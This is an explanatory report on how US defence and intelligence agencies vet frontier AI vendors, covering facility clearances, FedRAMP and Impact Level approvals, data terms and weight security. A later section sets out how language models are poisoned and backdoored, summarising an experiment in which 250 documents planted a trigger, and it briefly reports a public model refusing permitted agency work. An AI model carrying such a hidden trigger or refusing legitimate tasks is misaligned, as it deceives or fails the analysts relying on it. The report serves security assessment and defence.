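# How national security agencies vet frontier AI companies: security assurances, data terms and safety documentation

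## What must an agency find out before a commercial AI model sees sensitive data?

Since 2024 US defence and intelligence agencies have bought general-purpose AI from a few private companies and run it on networks that hold sensitive and secret data. The products are closely related to the public chatbots Claude (Anthropic), ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). Before a product handles an agency's data, officials have to assess the company, the computers the product runs on, what happens to the data and how the model behaves. The Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, is the buyer that appears most often in the public record.

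### What the agency is buying

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The frontier models discussed here are large language models. The vendor, meaning the company that supplies the model, runs enormous amounts of text through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. A user sends a prompt, which can be a single question or a question with a long document attached, and the computer uses the weights to compute an output. If the model has access to tools such as file search or an email account, it can also take a series of actions without a person directing each one.

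A model's weights do not change while people use it, so the model does not learn a secret when somebody types it in. The secret can get out if a machine along the way stored the prompt, or if the vendor later trained a new model on stored prompts. Because the weights are a file, a vendor can keep them on its own machines or hand over a copy, which gives an agency a choice about where the model runs.

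When the public uses a commercial model, the prompt travels over the internet to computers that the vendor owns or rents. The vendor can store the prompt, screen it for misuse and replace the model at short notice. An agency can instead use a cloud service that the government has assessed, often in a region reserved for government customers. A separate region is not always required. Google Cloud (2025) described the Gemini service it sells to DoD as running on its commercial cloud, which has passed the "High" tier of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that assesses the security of cloud services.

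For the most sensitive work, the vendor or a contractor delivers a copy of the weights to a closed network. Models in spy agencies typically run on servers that are not connected to the public internet, according to the Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. The vendor then cannot monitor how its model is used. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, accepted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot read DoD's prompts to Claude, or alter or shut down a model that DoD has already installed.

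Closed systems can still be insecure, though. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*. The official added that finding a weakness is not the same as exploiting it. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA declined to comment, so the public account rests on one anonymous source and one second-hand remark.

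### Levels of secrecy, and what DoD has bought

US rules sort classified information by the harm its release would do to national security: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. The government must also protect a large body of unclassified material, such as personnel files or technical drawings, which it calls controlled unclassified information.

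DoD grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they can handle, on a scale of Impact Levels (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and IL5 is stricter. IL6 covers data up to secret. IL7 is less clearly defined, and *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems".

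DoD did not start at the bottom of that scale and work up. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a defence software contractor, announced that intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's IL6 environment, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The IL6 accreditation cited in that announcement belonged to Palantir and AWS, so the model reached a secret network through other companies' approvals. In March 2025 DoD began using Claude Gov, a variant that Anthropic makes for national security users.

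On 14 July 2025, DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most DoD may spend under each award, and the announcement did not give the amount DoD had committed. The choice of xAI drew immediate attention because an update had recently led its chatbot, Grok, to produce antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler", as Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

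GenAI.mil, a portal that gives DoD's staff access to commercial models for unclassified work, opened on 9 December 2025 with only Gemini. On 1 May 2026, DoD announced agreements with seven companies to deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined hours later. Breaking Defense wrote that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for those networks, but a DoD spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts, and DoD gave no date for the models' arrival. DoD's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies "will provide resources to deploy", which commits DoD only to a plan and does not amount to clearance.

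ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, both at IL5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also promised to add Claude, but DoD and Anthropic disagreed over limits on its use, and DoD excluded the company as a supply chain risk. A court in California has since ruled that decision unlawful.

### One secret report

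Suppose an analyst must brief a superior in an hour on a forty-page secret report about a foreign missile unit. The analyst pastes the report into a chat window and asks for a one-page summary.

The company itself could be a security risk. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service might have corrupted the model's training data so that it plays down certain subjects and leaves important information out of a summary of a sensitive report. A more ordinary risk is that an engineer who maintains the service might read the report without authorization. An agency therefore wants to know who owns the company, who works there and whether it can protect sensitive information.

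Sensitive data can leak even when the company is honest and the model works perfectly. Chat software usually keeps a history, so a report that an analyst enters is exposed if an intruder gets into that history or if a colleague with no need to see the report can open the analyst's past conversations.

An agency must also find out what the vendor does with the data, because harm can occur even when the system works as designed. If the contract lets the vendor keep prompts and train on them, a sentence from a sensitive report might later appear in an answer to someone outside the agency. If an analyst enters a secret into a public chatbot, it leaves the government's control as soon as they send it, and a later promise to delete it doesn't undo the disclosure.

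The agency must also find out how the model behaves. When summarising a report, the model may write that a unit has moved when the report states only that one unconfirmed source believes so. It may also refuse the task, since the public version of Claude may reject documents with classified markings, a behaviour that Anthropic adjusted in Claude Gov, according to the Hindustan Times. Outside classified work, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access that suited the agency's work. The risk is greater if an analyst asks the model to send the summary to everyone who needs it, because the model then chooses the recipients.

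A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. Running the model on a closed network removes most of the risk that the vendor will keep prompts, because the vendor never receives them. It doesn't stop the model from presenting a rumour as fact in a summary, or protect against tampering that took place before the weights arrived. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This describes the technical risks well but doesn't cover the company supplying the model.

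### Who decides what

Within DoD, different offices handle these questions. The CDAO sets AI standards and made the July 2025 awards under its own purchasing authority. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs DoD's networks, accredits cloud environments at the Impact Levels. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency reviews the company itself and decides whether it may receive classified information. This took 18 months for Anthropic, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

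The NSA, the signals-intelligence agency, is also responsible for protecting national security systems, and its AI security centre develops and promotes good practice for those systems and for defence contractors. In June 2026, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and gave the NSA's director the job of determining which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any power to license models.

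The General Services Administration (GSA) is the central buyer for civilian agencies. It also has a role in FedRAMP and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try models before committing to one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, tests models but does not buy them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also advises GSA on evaluating models in everyday government work, under an agreement NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

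Much of this testing isn't designed to vet suppliers. The NSA's benchmarks measure how much damage a skilled user could do with a model, and developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed for a similar purpose. A model could appear harmless on every such test and still garble an analyst's report or run on an insecure server. An agency that wants to use the model has to check its reliability and the server's security itself, or rely on someone who has.

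### Assurance, evidence and check

An assurance is a vendor's statement that its product or conduct meets a requirement. Evidence is whatever supports that statement, and a check is when someone other than the vendor examines the evidence or tests the claim directly. For example, a vendor's letter saying it cannot see an agency's prompts is an assurance, while a network diagram and a log of outgoing connections are evidence. A government engineer can check the claim by going through the log or by confirming that the vendor's servers can't be reached from inside the network.

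A DoD memorandum of March 2026 asserted that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. In the lawsuit over Claude, Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not. DoD had strong reason to contradict this but ultimately did not, and its own file did not describe how such interference would work. This makes Anthropic's claim much stronger than a statement in a brochure. But the judge found only that the claim was undisputed, and no engineer's inspection of the network has been made public.

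Official announcements tend to treat the stages as one. At the launch of GenAI.mil, the War Department (2025) said that all tools on the portal were certified for IL5, "making them secure for operational use". That certification at least implies that somebody assessed the hosting. The department then claimed that grounding Gemini's answers in Google Search makes them reliable and "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented ones. It gave no figure or test to support this, and IL5 certification has no bearing on it, so the claim remains an assurance. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), has warned against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

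### Why so little of this is public

Some of the secrecy is easy to justify. A security assessment lists the weaknesses of a live system, a test on real intelligence work exposes the intelligence, and vendors have trade secrets to protect. The June 2026 order provides for nondisclosure terms alongside its classified benchmarks, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The secrecy also covers details that would seem to reveal little. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director spoke about the agency's part in the voluntary testing programme but did not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

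An outsider therefore cannot tell from silence whether anybody checked. The available evidence is press releases, statements from anonymous officials and the occasional lawsuit. A lawsuit has made Claude by far the best-documented case. It revealed, for example, that DoD and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations on each new Claude model before approving it for operations. The details come largely from the vendor's side of the case.

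Congress has also struggled to get information from DoD. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the department in July 2026 that it had yet to provide meaningful details of the testing and safeguards behind the May agreements. Warren (2026) asked for the text of all eight contracts, DoD's reasons for choosing Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and an account of the internal tests DoD uses to compare different vendors' models. She noted that, as evidence that AI was working, DoD had cited only usage figures of 1.3 million staff and tens of millions of prompts in five months.

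## Which approvals do the company and its system need?

Before an analyst can paste a secret report into a commercial model, the government must approve both the company that will handle classified information and the computers that will process the report. Different offices grant these approvals based on different evidence. A vendor can reduce the work by running its model inside another company's approved system.

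### Clearing the company

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may receive classified information. Despite its name, it covers the company itself, so a company with no secure building may still need one. Vendors whose staff do classified work at a government site or in another contractor's cleared building must also have one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). They can hold a "non-possessing" clearance, which gives access to classified material but does not let the company keep any at its own offices.

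A federal rule quoted in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* bars a company from applying for its own clearance, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it. A start-up therefore needs a customer before it can qualify to do that customer's classified work. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for buying commercial technology, previewed a plan to sponsor fast, temporary clearances so that start-ups can join classified discussions before they win a major contract (DefenseScoop, 2026).

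The sponsored company then sends its corporate records to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), signs a security agreement with DoD (DD Form 441) and completes the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests (SF-328), which asks about foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and customers. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, a company is ineligible if there is a reasonable basis to conclude that foreign dominance over its management may harm its classified work. A company with foreign investment can still often satisfy DCSA by accepting restrictions, such as keeping a foreign owner's representatives away from classified contracts.

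DCSA also vets the company's essential managers. Each of them needs a personal clearance at or above the level of the facility clearance before the company can receive it, as Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* explains. A Top Secret facility clearance therefore requires a Top Secret investigation of each manager. Any engineer who will handle classified data also needs a personal clearance, and DCSA is DoD's main agency for those background investigations.

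DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline" for approval, according to Jones. Jones also reports that the agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and, as of December 2025, returned 67% of them as incomplete. In June 2026, a DCSA official described an ambition to use AI to cut parts of the vetting of people and companies from "months to hours", with the software making small decisions and passing them up to a human (Defense One, 2026).

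### Approving the system

A cloud provider that wants government customers usually starts with FedRAMP. Under the route that existing services followed, the provider writes a system security plan, which describes the system's boundaries and how it meets each required safeguard, or "control". The National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue lists more than 1,000 controls, and most military systems have to meet several hundred, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of the approval process from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

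Suppose one control requires the provider to cancel an employee's access on the day they leave. The plan describes how the provider does this. The provider hires an accredited assessment firm to check whether it happens and record the result in a security assessment report. If former employees sometimes keep their access for a week, the provider adds this to a list of unfixed weaknesses, with a date for fixing it. An agency considering the service can read all three documents.

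FedRAMP is now replacing much of this paperwork. Its new rules replace the security plan with a short overview and a record of security decisions, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. A list of "accepted weaknesses" replaces the old list of fixes, which providers had mostly used to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. The grades Low, Moderate and High become Classes A to D.

The rules also rename the "FedRAMP authorization" a "FedRAMP Certification". Many people inside and outside government had wrongly believed that the old term meant the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service. Both terms are still in use, because the rules don't become mandatory for everyone until 1 January 2027 and certifications under the older route stay active until at least the end of 2028.

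DoD adds its own review, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) described in a June 2024 briefing, *DoD Cloud Authorization Process*. A DoD office that wants the service files a request and supplies at least two analysts to a validation team that DISA leads. The team reads the plan, the assessor's report and the list of weaknesses, sends the provider comments, and reviews the provider's responses. DISA staff then draft a recommendation, a DoD working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to sign a provisional authorization for IL4, IL5 or IL6. A signed authorization includes conditions and an expiry date.

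If the service already has FedRAMP approval, DISA builds on that package. For IL4 and IL5, it adds requirements about the connection to DoD, such as routing traffic through an approved gateway and having users log in with DoD credentials. Reviewers also consider which of the provider's staff manage the cloud and whether the cloud's control systems depend on the public internet.

The choice between IL4 and IL5 depends on whether the system is a "national security system", a term officials interpret differently. Commanders tend to see their own systems as critical, Carroll writes, and many programmes build their development systems to IL5 as a precaution because moving up from IL4 midway is disruptive.

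Even with a provisional authorization, the analyst can't use the tool until their part of DoD has an authorization to operate, which is a named official's written acceptance of the risk of running a system on a government network. DISA's provisional authorization covers the risk of the cloud service, according to the agency's briefing, while the authorization to operate covers mission risk. Software that is safe enough for drafting travel policy may be too risky when connected to a missile unit's files, even on identical servers.

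The official who signs the approval is supposed to read the assessor's report and the unfixed weaknesses, decide whether the tests covered enough of the system, order more tests if they did not, and attach conditions. A July 2025 DoD memorandum also requires the office using a cloud service to review the service's FedRAMP and DoD authorization documents, according to GovWin IQ's *Recent Defense Cloud Security Guidance and the Implications for Contractors*.

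In practice, the review can be less careful. Carroll found that authorizing officials are often generals or senior civilians, and that some are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. A package that "looks right" is then easier to get approved, however secure the system is. Carroll worked from documents, practitioners' accounts and an invented case about drone software, so the study is better evidence of how the process goes wrong than of how often it does.

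If the analyst's report contains intelligence from a protected source or method, the system may need a second authorization. Much of that intelligence is "sensitive compartmented information", and a system that holds it also needs authorization through the intelligence agencies' own chain of authority.

An authorization to operate can last up to three years, but software changes much faster, so continuous monitoring is meant to catch problems that arise in the meantime. To keep a DoD provisional authorization, a provider has to submit vulnerability scans every month, fix or mitigate vulnerabilities within 30, 90 or 180 days, and undergo a fresh assessment every year. The scans can catch an unpatched server, but they will not reveal that a new version of a model is worse at summarising, because nothing in the server's configuration is wrong. Carroll also found that agencies rarely carry out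 continuous monitoring in full, partly because it falls to the same overstretched staff, and that officials tend to revisit a system only when its authorization expires.

### Relying on someone else's approval

Under a practice called reciprocity, an agency can accept another agency's assessment of a cloud service instead of commissioning its own, which avoids repeating several hundred checks for every customer. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2023 and told agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment of an unclassified cloud service is adequate. The second agency still has to sign its own authorization to operate, because its mission and data are different.

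Reciprocity often fails inside DoD. Officials want different controls in different formats, and they cannot search each other's records for assessments they could reuse. They also have little reason to rely on a colleague's judgment, since they would still answer for a breach. Carroll reports that programme offices frequently give up and upload the old documents again as a new package.

An AI vendor can benefit from earlier work more easily by putting its model inside a system that already has approval. According to Carroll, one of these shared platforms can supply more than 80% of the controls required for applications built to run on it. Anthropic's *Claude for government* page says that FedRAMP and Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that AI models are "software components, not cloud services".

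The same model can therefore be approved on one platform but not on another. As of November 2026, Claude was available at FedRAMP High and IL5 through Amazon's government cloud, and at FedRAMP High but not IL5 through Google's. Anthropic's own API had neither approval. Claude for Government, the company's product for public agencies, runs on Palantir's platform, so officials have to look for it under Palantir's name in FedRAMP's public marketplace.

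OpenAI has also used the Amazon route. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (June 2026) announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for OpenAI and Nvidia models within Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing many companies' models.

On classified networks, the company with the approved system may be a prime contractor, which holds a contract directly with the government. Palantir filled this role for Anthropic, which was for a time the only one of DoD's four frontier AI vendors whose models the department used in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). The contractor's cleared staff can install and run the model. But if the vendor's engineers need to see a classified prompt to diagnose a fault, both they and their employer need clearances.

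Ordinary purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, pricing and contract terms. Congress also lets DoD pay for prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of those rules. They speed up the purchase, leave more of the terms open to negotiation and can lead to a larger production contract without a new competition. DoD used one for OpenAI's 2025 award. Such an agreement doesn't clear the company or authorize its system, because the information-security law covers a federal system however the agency bought it.

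### Anthropic's path

According to an August 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects as a company, but it did not put Claude on any network. The order's account of the clearance gives no start or end date, but it places the decision at a time when Anthropic's contract terms already barred DoD from certain uses of Claude. The judge noted that DoD did not then treat those limits as a security risk.

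The next approval in the order concerns the system. The judge wrote that in June 2025 the General Services Administration and DoD "granted Claude authorization" through FedRAMP for work at FedRAMP High and at IL4 and IL5. FedScoop's *Claude, Llama can now be used with highly sensitive data*, published that month, reported that Amazon had received the authorizations, which covered the use of Claude and Meta's Llama models in its government cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) also described the approval as one for use through Amazon's service. The judge's wording makes it sound as if officials had examined and approved the model.

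The approval also covered only some Claude models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) listed two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 in June 2024, nearly a year earlier, and its announcement of the approval said of newer models only that they might follow. AWS still authorizes each Claude model separately for its government cloud.

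When Anthropic won its two-year DoD award in July 2025, two of its older models were approved on Amazon's unclassified government cloud, and Claude was available on a secret network through Palantir. The two arrangements relied on different reviews. DoD's later decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk did not cancel the cloud approvals. In November 2026, Anthropic still listed Amazon's service as approved for IL5, although DoD had restricted the use of Claude in DoD contracts.

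### The reported fall in approval time

In May 2026, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express reported that newer AI companies said the US military had cut the time it takes to bring them onto secret and top-secret networks to less than three months. It had previously taken 18 months or longer.

The 18 months in that Reuters story refers to the process of joining a network, while Anthropic's figure is for DCSA's investigation of the company. Reuters did not name the companies that gave the new figure or say when they started counting. The starting point matters because Carroll found that programme managers tend to count from contract award and authorizing officials from the arrival of a complete package. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline data on approval times and found none.

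The companies may also have started from very different positions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, four of the eight that signed DoD's classified-network agreements that month, already sold cloud services to the department. According to Carroll, claims of very fast authorization nearly always come from programmes that have already built the necessary systems and know the officials. Three months is therefore plausible for some companies, but it is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would wait.

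In September 2025 the Department of War announced a new process for managing cyber risk, saying that the old one relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The new process has five phases, from design to operations, and emphasises automated monitoring, reuse of earlier assessments and a smaller set of critical controls. The department did not withdraw the old rules at once. In July 2026 its chief information officer's online library still listed the instruction that sets out the older framework.

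Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 goes further, listing authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with problems in test and evaluation, contracting and data sharing (Department of War, 2026). It calls for rapid reciprocity and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

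The memorandum does not list what the board may waive, but the waivers could cover a great deal. The law requires agencies to protect their systems and a government official to accept the risk, while the choice of controls and the evidence the official demands are largely matters of policy.

Hegseth also ordered that vendors' latest models be available to DoD within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. In the approval process that Anthropic and Amazon went through in 2025, one of the first models approved was nearly a year old. The memorandum's stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

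Congress has put pressure on authorizing officials through section 1521 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires deadlines for authorization decisions, a way to appeal delays and written reasons for them. Previously, officials could be blamed for a breach but faced no penalty for keeping useful software waiting, so delay was the safe choice. The section does not apply to the intelligence agencies' authorizing officials.

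FedRAMP 20x, the programme's new, more automated route, probably had little effect on the three-month figure. It covers only unclassified services, and according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) it opened beyond its pilot phase in June 2026, a month after the Reuters report. For unclassified products, it removes work such as writing the long security plan and filling in many of the templates by hand. Anthropic is using it to seek approval for Claude Enterprise, its ordinary business product, which had no FedRAMP authorization as of November 2026.

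Whether the faster process is weaker depends on how DoD saved the time. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 federal projects, which Carroll cites, found that approvals took as long as 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to the websites that held the required forms. Removing those delays does not weaken security, but waiving a control or shortening an assessor's tests might weaken it considerably. DoD has not said publicly which of these changes saved the time.

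### What each approval examines

These approvals are separate from tests of the model itself and were not designed to judge how it behaves. Carroll found that the assessors often know little about AI.

| Approval | Who decides | What it examines | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | DCSA | The company's ownership, foreign ties and senior managers | Corporate records, SF-328, DD Form 441, managers' clearances |
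| Staff clearance | A government agency, usually after a DCSA investigation | Whether one person can be trusted with classified information | Background investigation |
| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP, often with a sponsoring agency | The security of an unclassified cloud service | Provider's security documents, independent assessor's report, list of weaknesses |
| DoD provisional authorization (IL4 to IL6) | DISA's authorizing official | Whether a cloud service is secure enough for DoD data at a given level | FedRAMP package or new assessment, DISA's validation, monthly scans |
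| Authorization to operate | An authorizing official in the agency that will use the system | The risk of running one system, with its users and data, for one mission | The packages above, any extra tests, the remaining weaknesses |

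## How can an agency check the security of the company that trains the model?

A facility clearance covers a company's ownership and managers, and a cloud authorization covers the computers that run the model for the government. But the company trained the model earlier, on other machines and largely on text from the public web. If somebody corrupted the model during training, the agency would install the corrupted version on its secure network. To rule this out, the agency has to know how well the company protects itself, and it has few ways to confirm what the company says.

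### What can go wrong before delivery

If somebody stole the weights, a foreign intelligence service could experiment on the copy in private until it found wording that makes the model ignore instructions or leave facts out. It could then plant that wording in documents that American analysts are likely to read. The stolen copy would not contain the analyst's secret report, because a model does not learn from use. But the theft would be worse if the vendor had trained a special version on classified material, since those weights might reveal some of it.

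An employee could copy the weights too, and might be able to alter them. The clearance process does little to prevent this, because engineers who assemble training data for the public model don't need a clearance, even if a closely related model ends up on a secret network.

Staff also know things that are not recorded in any file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways a company's training techniques could leak, and notes that a short conversation can be enough to reveal some of these techniques. Such leaks mostly threaten the technical lead of the company and the country, and are less of a direct danger to an agency using the model.

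An attacker can also corrupt a model without getting into the company. Vendors collect training text from the web, so an attacker can publish text there for them to collect. Corrupting training data so that a model's output is wrong or under someone else's control is called data poisoning. According to a 2023 estimate, an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

The hardest poisoning to notice creates a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In one earlier experiment, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A model with such a backdoor might summarise the analyst's reports well for months and make mistakes only in those that mention one person. A closed network would not keep the trigger out, because the analyst could paste an intercepted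 document containing it into the chat.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share would be roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. Larger models need more training data, so on this assumption they should be harder to poison.

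In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to poison a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scaled the training data to the size of the model, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

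Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until it reached the trigger and then produce gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

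The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which a vendor teaches a trained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

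Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as it had before the poisoning. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely activated the backdoor. A government tester could therefore try a phrase that differs from the trigger by one word and see nothing wrong.

The experiment does not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model, or could. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and writing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than subtly slanting a summary. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training run survives the safety training that vendors do afterwards. Earlier studies are inconclusive. One found that gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion weights. Another found that backdoors last better in larger models, but those backdoors were not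 planted during the main training run.

In a separate test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The practical danger to a frontier model is therefore uncertain, but the experiment does undermine the idea that a vendor is safe because its training set is enormous. A government review of Grok reportedly found it prone to data poisoning.

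### How well the companies protect themselves

The usual yardstick for protecting model weights comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a company's weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

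RAND then defined five security levels by the attacker a company could withstand. A company at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. A company at SL5 could withstand a state that had made it a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website. A company that supplies models to intelligence agencies is an obvious target for such a state. The speaker said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer as companies confined the weights to data centres.

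The vendors publicly promise less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's written standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. xAI said in its August 2025 risk framework that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Neither company claimed it could keep out a foreign intelligence service, the attacker that matters most to DoD.

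Outsiders have published little that would test these assurances. Commercial auditors check large vendors against general standards such as SOC 2, but those standards were written for ordinary business services, and customers usually see the reports only under confidentiality terms. DoD has not published an assessment of how well any of its AI vendors protects model weights.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet staff, running joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and improving security at data centres. The partnerships could strengthen a vendor's defences considerably, and officials who work closely with a company may learn a good deal about its weaknesses. But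 a company can decline, and the memorandum does not make partnership a condition of selling to the government.

### What Congress has required

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on the security of the AI that DoD uses. Section 1512 mostly concerns the department's own practices. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025), DoD had 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy. The policy must address tampering with models, supply chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which an attacker hides malicious code in the file that stores a model. DoD also had to review how well its existing practices work and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026.

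AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) records that DoD must write a framework of cyber and physical security practices for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft. DoD must then change its procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow those practices. The requirements can apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with DoD, and they cover the weights, source code and training data.

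The strictest requirements are meant for the most capable systems, and should protect them about as well as the government protects its own national security systems. As written, this standard is well above what Anthropic and xAI promised in 2025. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, predicts that DoD will enforce the framework partly through its existing scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

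However, the section leaves DoD a lot of discretion. It sets a deadline for a status update to Congress, but none for the framework or the contract requirements. DoD must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section mentions insider threats only in connection with DoD's own workforce, although its rules on tampering and theft could also cover a vendor's employees.

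The definition of a covered company may also leave a gap, because it refers to a company that has an agreement with DoD. A model can reach a secret network through another contractor, as Claude first did through Palantir. If the company that trained the model has no DoD agreement of its own, the rules might not cover its training operation unless the contractor has to pass them on.

A third provision, section 6601, gives the NSA's AI security centre the job of writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. Guidance binds a vendor only if a contract or regulation adopts it.

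The deadlines for the section 1512 policy and the section 1513 status update both fell on 16 June 2026. Neither section requires DoD to publish those documents, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it missed a deadline or met it in private. In *The NDAA*, a July 2026 commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) still described the framework as something to watch for. They expected DoD to favour speed when it weighed the costs, because the Defence Secretary's January strategy memorandum had done so.

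The June White House memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials until early October to submit a joint strategy setting baseline AI security practices, along with standard methods for testing AI systems. White House officials review both before any publication.

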